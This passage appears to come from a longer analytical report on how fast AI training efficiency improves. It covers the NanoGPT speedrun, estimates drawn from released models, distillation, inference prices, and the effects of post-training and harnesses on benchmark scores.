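*Rethinking LLM Advancement* tests larger models than Gundlach and colleagues did, but only two sizes. A team at the University of Chicago used nanoGPT, a compact open-source program for training models like OpenAI's GPT-2, to train models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. The team found the step at which each modified model first matched the baseline's final loss, then divided 50,000 by that number. If a modified model never matched it, the team used that model's best loss as the target instead.

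| Change | Gain, 50M parameters | Gain, 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The first three changes combined almost as well as multiplying their separate gains would predict (3.65× and 1.92×), unlike the changes in the other study. FlashAttention hardly changed the number of steps, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. It rearranges the calculation so that the chip waits less for memory, which raises utilisation in the accounting identity but doesn't change $G$.

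Multi-query and sparse attention both hurt the smaller model. Attention is the part of a Transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. Multi-query attention shares some stored information between parallel attention calculations, and sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens. These methods save memory or computation on long texts, but a small model trained on short passages has little need for those savings. Both methods did better on the larger model, and the team concludes that their benefits depend on scale.

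The published numbers for these two methods are slightly inconsistent, though. On the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, better than the baseline's 3.542, so by the team's definition its gain should be above 1, but it is reported as 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem to a lesser degree (3.535 against 3.542). If the losses are right, the case for scale dependence is stronger than the team claims, because sparse attention went from harmful to clearly helpful.

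The team describes the first three changes as independent of computation, but their combined gain fell from 3.48× on the small model to 1.80× on one roughly twice its size. The short runs may partly explain the drop. The full-size nanoGPT needs about 600,000 steps to converge, so a test that stops at 50,000 partly measures which version learns faster at the start. The 3.48× gain is real for the small model and that length of run.

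### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100s. Ecosyste.ms' *NanoGPT (124M) in 3 minutes*, a February 2025 copy of the contest's documentation, sets out the rules. Contestants may change almost anything except the stream of training and test text, and they must submit enough runs to rule out luck as the reason their average loss meets the target.

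The starting code took 45 minutes in May 2024. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported a record of 77.34 seconds, down from 79.7. This is 35 times as fast as the starting code on the same eight chips. An older copy of the documentation, Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7*, gives 90 minutes for the starting code on eight A100s, the previous Nvidia generation, so the newer chips doubled the speed.

| Date | Record | Main changes |
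|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Starting code |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | Better learning rate, rotary position encoding |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 min | New optimiser, Muon |
| Mid-October 2024 | 12.0 min | Newer architecture, Muon's work split between GPUs, software upgrade |
| Early November 2024 | 8.2 min | Extra connections between layers |
| Late November 2024 | 5.0 min | Longer passages of text, with a faster attention library |
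| January 2025 | 3.0 min | Extra embeddings, 8-bit arithmetic in the last layer, many small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | Dozens of further records, with more work on optimisers and kernels |
| June 2026 | 1.29 min | Latest reported record |

Most of the early speed-up came from the model learning more from each token. By January 2025, it reached the target after 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, nearly 14 times fewer. The number of tokens processed per second had risen by only about 10%, because some changes made each step faster while others added roughly as much work.

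Muon is the best-known invention from the contest. An optimiser calculates a matrix of changes for each matrix of parameters, and a few directions usually dominate the changes. If the matrix of changes is $M = USV^{\top}$, where the entries of $S$ give the strength of each direction, Muon replaces it with approximately $UV^{\top}$, so that every direction has a similar strength. According to the contest's documentation, Muon needs about 1.5 times fewer training examples, with a time overhead of less than 2%.

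METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified all 77 records up to March 2026, when the total speed-up was 31×. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries gave 6.7×, adaptations of existing ideas gave 3.0×, and new inventions gave 1.6×. These three factors multiply to roughly the total. Most of the first 20 records updated an old-fashioned starting point with published research.

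This makes the headline rate misleading. The record fell 15-fold in the first eight months, but only 2.3-fold from February 2025 to June 2026, or about 1.9× a year. METR cites two analyses that go back to the original GPT-2 of 2019 and estimate that efficiency per FLOP grew 1.6× to 1.7× a year. I think these slower rates better indicate what a competent developer could expect after adopting the known methods.

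Improvements in training methods may not be steady. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. Contestants had published many of the newest improvements only in the contest's code, so someone who followed only research papers would have missed them.

### Speed-ups written by AI models

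Four of the records up to March 2026 are credited to both a person and an AI agent, a system in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps. METR rates all four as fairly shallow improvements, though one agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed. Nobody has disclosed how much guidance the agents had or how many attempts failed, so we can learn little from four cases about how agents compare with people.

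Prime Intellect, an AI company, later let agents work on the speedrun with much less human involvement and released logs from about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. The June 2026 record also came from work on using AI to improve AI, according to Wang, so agents can now at least contribute to record-setting runs.

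Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a more controlled test, which the company repeats for each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without changing the results enough to fail a set of tests. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3×. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52×. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

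Anthropic warns against reading the 52× as a speed-up for real training, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. If the whole gain came from higher utilisation, with the same arithmetic in the same number format, the starting code must have used less than 2% of the chip's peak rate, far below the usual 20% to 60%. Some of the gain may have come from lower precision or less arithmetic, but a tuned training program would gain less from those changes too.

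The comparison between models is more informative because the task stayed the same. In eleven months, the models went from roughly matching a few hours of skilled human work on a well-defined optimisation problem to far exceeding it. This suggests that an owner with poorly tuned code could now get large gains from a fixed set of chips without hiring many experts. It is much weaker evidence that a leading company with well-tuned code could make similar gains.

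### From a small task to a frontier run

A speedrun entry from early 2025 used about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. Llama 3.1 405B used about 70 million times as much. Training runs at these two scales differ in several ways besides how much inefficiency remains in the code.

The gain from a training method can grow or shrink as computation increases. The speedrun's organisers expect some of its methods not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. They tested this once, by using the contest's October 2024 code to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched GPT-2's score on a sentence-completion test for $233, compared with $576 using the earlier code, which cut the cost by a factor of 2.5. On the contest's small model, that month's code was about 3.5 times faster than the contest's starting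 code. The two comparisons use different targets, but they suggest that most of the gain remained when the model was twelve times larger, though frontier models are hundreds of times larger still.

The speedrun fits in one server, while a frontier run spreads the model over thousands of chips and loses some time to communication and failures. A method that saves arithmetic but requires more communication could win the speedrun but slow down a large run. A method that only reduces traffic between servers could speed up a large run, but nobody would enter it in the speedrun because it would have no benefit there.

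Speedrun contestants can also make many more attempts than a frontier developer can. Ten thousand speedrun attempts at 80 seconds each take fewer than 2,000 GPU-hours, not counting set-up, while training Llama 3.1 405B once took about 31 million. Contestants can therefore tune dozens of settings to one model, one dataset and one target loss, and only the successes appear in the record. A frontier developer has to choose most settings from smaller trials and hope they still work at full scale.

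Some gains do carry over to larger models. METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted Muon, which began as an entry in a contest on eight GPUs. Their choice is good evidence that Muon helps at that scale, but it doesn't show that the gain is still 1.5×.

Small experiments can also make a good method look useless. A researcher who tested sparse attention only on the 50-million-parameter nanoGPT would have seen training become half as efficient and might well have dropped it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that other methods reduce efficiency at every scale a researcher can test with little compute and improve it only at larger scales.

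## Estimates from the record of released models

Small experiments do not establish how much improved methods help in full-size models. Released models provide evidence at that scale, and their developers have already paid for the training. For each model, a researcher collects the release date, an estimate of the training computation, and the score on some test. If a 2023 model reached a score with 10²⁴ FLOP and a 2025 model reached the same score with 10²³, the computation needed fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2× a year.

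This kind of estimate covers everything that changed between the two models, including the training data, which the ablations left out. But the comparison isn't controlled. The models usually come from different companies, which trained them for different purposes and often don't publish how much computation they used.

### The eight-month halving time

The first well-known estimate was for image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained 15 published models and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. According to Epoch AI, that equals a halving every 16 months.

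For language models, the standard reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, about 231 of which had enough published detail to use. The measure was loss on three standard collections of English text. Few of the models had exactly the same loss, so the team fitted a formula to all of them:

$$L = \frac{A}{(P\,e^{pt})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D\,e^{dt})^{\beta}}$$

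Here $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training data, and $t$ is the time in years since a reference date. The rates $p$ and $d$ describe how quickly better methods make each parameter and each piece of data more effective. Training computation is roughly proportional to $P \times D$, so the computation needed for a given loss falls at the rate $p + d$.

The result was a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 14 months. That is 2.7× a year, with a range from 1.8× to 5.3×, and is the source of the widely quoted "3× a year". The usual total for 2012 to 2023, 22,000×, equals about ten years at this rate.

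The team tried about 90 versions of the formula. Versions in which the benefit of more parameters or data could change fitted almost as well as the chosen one, so the historical record can't show whether developers kept finding new improvements or, as the ablations suggest, mostly got more out of a few scale-dependent ones. The estimate covers only the main training run. The team also found that growth in computation contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did.

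### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Loss on old text collections says little about coding or mathematics, while benchmarks for those skills often last only a year or two before the best models score near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by placing many benchmarks on one scale:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(a_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

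$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $a_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimated capability is 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, and the best available model has improved by about 0.55 units a year.

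The next step is to separate computation from methods. With $F$ for training computation, the team assumes

$$C_m = k \ln F + b$$

where $k$ is the benefit of more computation and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. To find $k$, the team used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, Meta used the same methods and data for every size, so differences in capability should come from computation alone. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

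$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The uncertainty range of 1× to 50× a year is so wide mainly because $k$ comes from only 12 models and appears in the exponent. The Llama 2 family gives a $k$ of 0.20 and a rate of 4×, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. Estimating $k$ from all models with known computation lowers the rate to about 3×, and a simple regression on date and computation raises it to 20×.

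If training computation is held fixed, the estimate is just the rise in $b$, which makes it easier to interpret. Capability would still grow by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), a little over half the 0.55 units a year at the frontier.

### Later models with the same training computation

The team also checked both results directly, without the formula for $k$ and $b$. For fixed capability, they grouped models of similar capability and tracked the least computation that any of them had used. This minimum fell by between 2× and 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. Extrapolating from short periods can produce absurd figures. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation, which extrapolates to a fall of more than 200 million times in a year.

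The check with fixed computation is closer to the case of a fixed chip stock. Ho and colleagues started from a model that was at the frontier when it came out, took later models with training computation within a factor of 1.4 of a chosen level, and fitted a line through the successive best ones. These are all the results:

| Training computation, log₁₀ FLOP | In FLOP | Models | Capability units gained per year |
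|---|---|---|---|
| 23.05 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 | 1.6 |
| 23.15 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 6 | 0.9 |
| 23.25 | 1.8 × 10²³ | 7 | 0.4 |
| 23.55 | 3.5 × 10²³ | 6 | 0.1 |
| 23.75 | 5.6 × 10²³ | 6 | 0.3 |
| 23.85 | 7.1 × 10²³ | 6 | 0.3 |
| 23.95 | 8.9 × 10²³ | 7 | 0.3 |
| 24.05 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 0.3 |
| 24.45 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 | 0.4 |
| 24.55 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 10 | 0.5 |
| 24.65 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 | 0.4 |
| 24.75 | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 9 | 0.8 |
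| 24.85 | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 6 | 0.7 |
| 24.95 | 8.9 × 10²⁴ | 6 | 0.8 |
| 25.25 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 5 | 0.4 |
| 25.35 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 7 | 0.3 |
| 25.45 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 9 | 0.2 |
| 26.55 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 | 1.2 |
| 26.65 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 | 1.2 |

The median is 0.4 units a year. At that rate, a developer would need about 2.6 years to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 without increasing its training computation. At the main estimate of 0.3 units a year, it would need 3.5 years.

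All 19 rows show a gain, but they aren't 19 independent pieces of evidence. Neighbouring ranges overlap by about two-thirds, so the same model can appear in up to three rows. Only about seven of the ranges are separate from one another, and the last two rows may well describe the same three models. The gains don't rise or fall steadily with computation, and the team says it has too few models to test whether progress depends on scale.

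The country in the worked example used 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its first year, so it falls in the 25.45 row, where the gain is 0.2 units a year. With a $k$ of 0.168, that corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.3×, close to the 3× that the example assumed. The match is partly luck, since the two rows above the 25.45 row would give about 6× and 11×.

A comparison over a longer period gives a similar estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training computation as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from this pair that efficiency grew 2× to 5× a year.

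### Catching up with a known capability

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives much higher figures. It measures catch-up progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress, the contribution of better methods to capabilities that no earlier model had, is harder to measure because it depends on what would have happened if someone had tried to reach the new capability with the old methods and far more computation.

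The author combined Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index averages ten benchmarks. At five-point intervals on the index, the author tracked the least computation any model had used to reach that score, and fitted a line to the successive records from 2023 to 2025. The computation needed fell at a median rate of 16× a year. An average with subjective weights gave 57×, which the title rounds to 60×.

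The rates for individual scores ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. The highest rate is for a score of 45, where the data cover less than seven months and begin with Grok 3, which used a great deal of computation. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level, apparently with far less. The author notes that training methods did not improve tenfold in that week, and therefore expected a more cautious 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

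In the discussion under the MIRI post, a critic argued that the result came mainly from two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When the author repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16× and the average fell to 44×, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thinks the method overstates progress, because newer developers have had more chance to train for the benchmarks and newer models spend more computation on each answer. But the author and the critic agree that 3× a year is too low an estimate for catch-up.

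Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after its Qwen2.5-72B, performed better and used about a tenth of the training computation. But it was more expensive to run, because it cost about as much per token and wrote many more tokens per answer. An owner with a fixed number of chips would use less computation on training but could serve fewer users.

### Distillation

Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers know that the goal is possible and may know how the leader reached it. They can also distill the leader's model, which means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of the larger "teacher" model. The student may learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities contain more information than the text, which shows only the token that came next.

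Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model. It kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% as much training computation. In a record of released models, this looks like a 33-fold improvement in efficiency. But a developer starting from nothing would have to train BERT first, so producing DistilBERT would take 103% of BERT's training computation, although the finished model would take less computation to run.

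Distillation can keep producing gains even after everyone uses it, because a student model of a given size improves each time its developer finds a better teacher. These gains would probably slow if nobody could train larger teachers. A developer whose own stock of chips is frozen can still benefit as long as others keep building larger models and it has access to their outputs.

### The price of a given score

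*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of inference rather than training. For each model, it multiplies the number of tokens needed to complete a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME) and software engineering (SWE-bench Verified).

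The lowest price for a given score fell by about 5× to 10× a year. The software engineering sample had only 13 data points and is also consistent with no fall. Prices can fall because companies accept lower profits, so the team looked separately at models that anyone can download and run, where competition should keep prices close to costs. For these models, the price of a given score fell by about 4.6× a year. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the team attributes about 3× a year to better algorithms, which here include better data and distillation.

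This 3× is weaker support for the older 3× for training than it seems, because it measures the cost of using models, covers a different period, and depends on which models are included. When all downloadable models are included, not only the cheapest at each score, the price of a given score on the science test fell by only 1.2× a year, less than hardware prices did.

The study also estimates how fast scores rise at a constant price, which is close to the situation of an owner with a fixed number of chips for inference. On the science test, scores rose about half as fast at a constant price as when the price could rise. By the fitted trends, a model that scored 50% would be followed a year later by one that scored 79% if the price could rise, but only 66% if it could not. The difference was smaller in mathematics and software engineering. A constant price is not quite equivalent to a fixed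 number of chips, because the same money buys more computing power each year.

### Estimates of different quantities

Estimates of "algorithmic progress" are often quoted side by side, although they hold different things fixed:

| Source | Held fixed | What changes | Change per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | Computation for the main training run | 2.7× less | 1.8× to 5.3× |
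| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main estimate | Capability on the joint scale | Training computation | 6× less | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct check | Training computation | Capability | 0.4 units more | 0.1 to 1.6 units |
| MIRI | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | Least training computation of any model | 16× to 60× less | 2× to 200× (author's forecast) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price study | Score on one benchmark | Price of running the test | 5× to 10× less | 2× to 26× (science and mathematics) |

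The choice matters for policy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the 3× rate to chip counts: if a model took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022, a model of the same capability would take about 1,000 in 2024. At MIRI's rate of 20×, it would take 25. Catch-up progress is the right quantity for an inspector estimating how small a cluster could reproduce a known dangerous capability, but it doesn't measure how soon the owner of those 10,000 chips could train a model better than any that exists.

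### Separating scale from efficiency

The best developers tend to have the best methods, the best data and the most chips. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can distort the 2024 estimate. The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. If developers with better methods choose larger or smaller training runs than the others, the fit mixes the benefit of better methods with the benefit of scale.

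The bias can go either way. If developers with better methods also use more data, a researcher will overestimate the effect of data and underestimate progress in methods. But a company with much better methods might lead the market with a modest training run, while its rival needs a huge one. The researcher would then underestimate the effect of scale and overestimate progress in methods.

Whitfill tested this with simulated models whose true rate of progress was 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and the quality of methods produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. These figures depend on an assumption about how much developers differ, so they show only that the bias could be large.

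One piece of evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. The logarithmic rate of progress is the benefit of an extra year divided by the benefit of extra data, $\beta$. Experiments that keep the method fixed put $\beta$ at about 0.37, while the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. If bias explained the whole difference, the fit would overstate this rate about ninefold. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would reduce it from 2.7× a year to about 1.12×.

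The original paper attributes its low $\beta$ to the scale of the models in the dataset. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, because the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, nevertheless wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that the objection is potentially devastating. The 2025 paper partly avoids the problem because it estimates $k$ within the Llama families.

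The best evidence would come from models trained with unusually large or small amounts of computation for their year, but developers train few of these, and more data on typical models would not help much. Epoch AI adds that developers have little reason to make methods work well with small amounts of computation, so the record may make computation look more essential than it is. Developers under a chip limit would have a strong reason to make such methods work.

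### Better data rather than better algorithms

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the widely cited rates combine several kinds of progress. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, such as better architectures and optimisers, have improved efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer itself. He regards most of the eight-month halving time as a side effect of scale dependence, for the reason found in the ablations. He attributes the 3× a year improvement in inference mainly to distilling ever better large models into small ones.

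Byrnes says that he has no experience of training language models, and many of his figures are guesses. He does offer one useful check. Nanochat, a small open-source model that Andrej Karpathy trained on eight H100s, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests how this might break down:

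$$600 = 6 \text{ (hardware)} \times 5 \text{ (algorithms)} \times 2.5 \text{ (use of hardware)} \times 8 \text{ (data)}$$

On that split, better algorithms and data together gave 40×, or about 1.7× a year. This agrees with the 1.6× to 1.7× that METR cites for progress since GPT-2, but both figures are for models that are very small by current standards.

A developer with a fixed number of chips can still improve its data by filtering web pages or paying experts to write solutions. Only the gains from distillation depend on larger teacher models.

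The record doesn't show clearly how much depends on such teachers. When the 2025 team added known distilled models to its main analysis, the rate changed only from 6× to 5×, which seems to count against Byrnes's view. But companies rarely disclose distillation, and the team thinks some leading models may have learned partly from others, so the sample without known distilled models probably still contains some.

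### Missing figures for closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the computation behind their recent models, so researchers either estimate it or leave the models out. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less computation, but the MIRI analysis has no reliable figure for o1's computation. The record for that level therefore starts with Grok 3, and the later fall in the computation needed to reach it looks steeper than it may have been. In other cases, leaving out a model could make progress look too slow, because the missing model could be a recent, efficient one.

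Errors in the estimates also bias the result, because a method that selects the model with the least computation at each score tends to pick models whose computation has been underestimated. An early version of the MIRI analysis gave about 200× a year, partly because of wrong entries for two small models.

Most of the estimates also leave out computation for post-training. The MIRI author thinks post-training used less than 10% as much computation as the main run for most models in the sample, though Grok 4 used much more. As post-training grows, two models with the same recorded computation may differ greatly in total computation.

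### Which estimate fits a fixed chip stock

None of these studies observed a developer whose whole chip stock stayed the same. The closest evidence is the growth in capability at fixed training computation, which is 0.3 to 0.4 units a year, or roughly half to three-quarters of the pace at the frontier. This rate applies to a developer with a fixed chip stock while the rest of the world keeps buying chips, because that developer can still copy published methods and learn from other companies' models. The 16× to 60× catch-up rates apply only if the developer is trying to match a capability that others have already reached.

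If everyone's chips were frozen, progress would probably be slower than the record suggests. Developers would have no larger models to distill from, and the computation available for experiments would stop growing. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past improvements would never have happened without cheaper computation, because researchers found them by trial and error. That is plausible but hard to test. Developers would also put more effort into work with small computation budgets, which would offset some of the slowdown.

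The 3× a year assumed in the worked example is therefore a reasonable middle figure for one country whose chips are frozen while the rest of the world keeps adding them. Under a worldwide freeze, the 1.7× from the GPT-2 comparisons may be a better starting point, though even those gains came while researchers had more chips to experiment on every year.

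## Comparisons of one model with different post-training, thinking time and tools

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that none of the estimates from released models fully captures improvements in post-training. Researchers fill part of this gap by taking one base model, changing only its post-training, thinking time or tools, and comparing the scores.

The main training run teaches a model to predict text, which gives it many abilities that it uses unreliably. Reinforcement learning, for instance on code that has to pass tests, makes the model use successful approaches more often. Longer reasoning helps because each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so it can work in steps and go back over its mistakes. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. It determines what the model sees at each step and what it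 can do.

### Early estimates

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic estimate of these gains. The table shows some of their results, each from the kind of test that the technique was meant to improve.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
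| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 | none | 10× |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 | none | 80× |
| Writing 100 solutions and submitting the one a trained checker rates highest | over 26 | 0.05% | 200× |

The checker in the last row came from an experiment with school mathematics problems. Researchers had a model attempt each of 7,500 problems 100 times, then trained it to predict which attempts were correct. With this checker, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion that had been trained on the problems but had no checker. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train.

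A high gain can also mean that extra training computation does little for that test. For one Google model, fine-tuning on scientific papers and taking a majority vote over many answers gave a calculated gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark. The team considers some of its estimates of this kind implausible. The measure is meaningless for tasks that a model without tools cannot do. The team also suspects that, as in the ablations, the gains from several techniques would not fully multiply.

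### The step to reasoning models

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg compared OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, its likely base. They fitted a curve to the scores and training computation of OpenAI's GPT models, and estimated from it that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training computation to match o1 on difficult science questions. Other pairs of models and other tests gave gains between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the original training computation.

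Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a cleaner test, because users can switch its extended thinking on and off. Ho and Berg compared both settings with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. Because gains multiply, a total of 10× would mean that each contributed about 3.2×. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Even with it switched off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so some of the gain credited to training may come from longer answers.

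The pairs are partly guesswork, because Ho and Berg assume that Claude 3.7 is Claude 3.5 plus reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. The gain also varies a lot between tasks. Scores on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning barely helped with creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken.

Trends over time show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures that mostly cover mathematics and programming, but not on WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives the model five attempts and no external tools. The WeirdML series includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a speed-up could easily go undetected.

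### Reinforcement learning on a fixed base model

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their own chess models to avoid guesswork about base models. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then took copies from different stages of the main training and trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning, giving a reward only when every move was correct.

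Over the range they tested, the score $R$ rose with the logarithm of the computation $C$ spent on reinforcement learning:

$$R = R_0 + B \log_{10}\frac{C}{C_0}$$

Each tenfold increase in computation adds $B$ points to the starting score $R_0$. With a fixed chip stock, a developer who has used its whole cluster for one week would need nine more weeks for the next $B$ points and another 90 weeks for the $B$ points after that, unless it finds a more efficient method. $B$ was larger for models that had seen more data in their main training, so a developer who can't get a better base model gains less from each extra week.

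Reinforcement learning improved the models' success rate on a single attempt much more than their chance of solving a chess puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, which hardly changed for the larger models. Much of the benefit therefore came from solving puzzles more reliably that the models could already solve sometimes, although on hard puzzles they also began to find correct moves that they had almost never produced before. Reliability is useful when chips are scarce, because one answer can replace several attempts. Chess is a narrow domain and these models are small, but a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics also gained more from reinforcement learning after longer main training.

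Reinforcement learning now takes a larger share of computation than the techniques of 2023 did. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share to give reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total computation grew. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* warned that if reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the limit of total training computation within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total. With a fixed number of chips, further growth would have to come from longer runs, more efficient software, or chips taken from other work.

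### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems. The model receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI suspected that the official harness for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was lowering its models' scores. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest moves when the history became too long. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history, instead of deleting moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,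 and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

That was a developer's test of its own model, but ARC Prize found a similar effect with a newer one. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same set of games, which ARC Prize does not publish in full. The Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept its hidden reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize published the cost of each run:

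| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in $1,000, Standard | Cost in $1,000, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. With both harnesses set to maximum effort, the score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% and the cost fell by a third. Cost is an imperfect measure of computation, but the model also used 49% fewer tokens in the cases it solved with both harnesses, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

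This gain is not growth over time, though. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and already uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, so customers of those products would have gained nothing in September. An observer who knew only the 62.7% figure would have badly underestimated the model. This error can occur even when a model doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

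### How much harnesses usually matter

Other comparisons mostly show smaller effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on general-assistant tasks that involve web searches and files. On the harder tasks, changing the harness changed GPT-5.5's accuracy by 6 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 14. After Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, the difference for Opus was 28 points. One harness had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most on the harder tasks.

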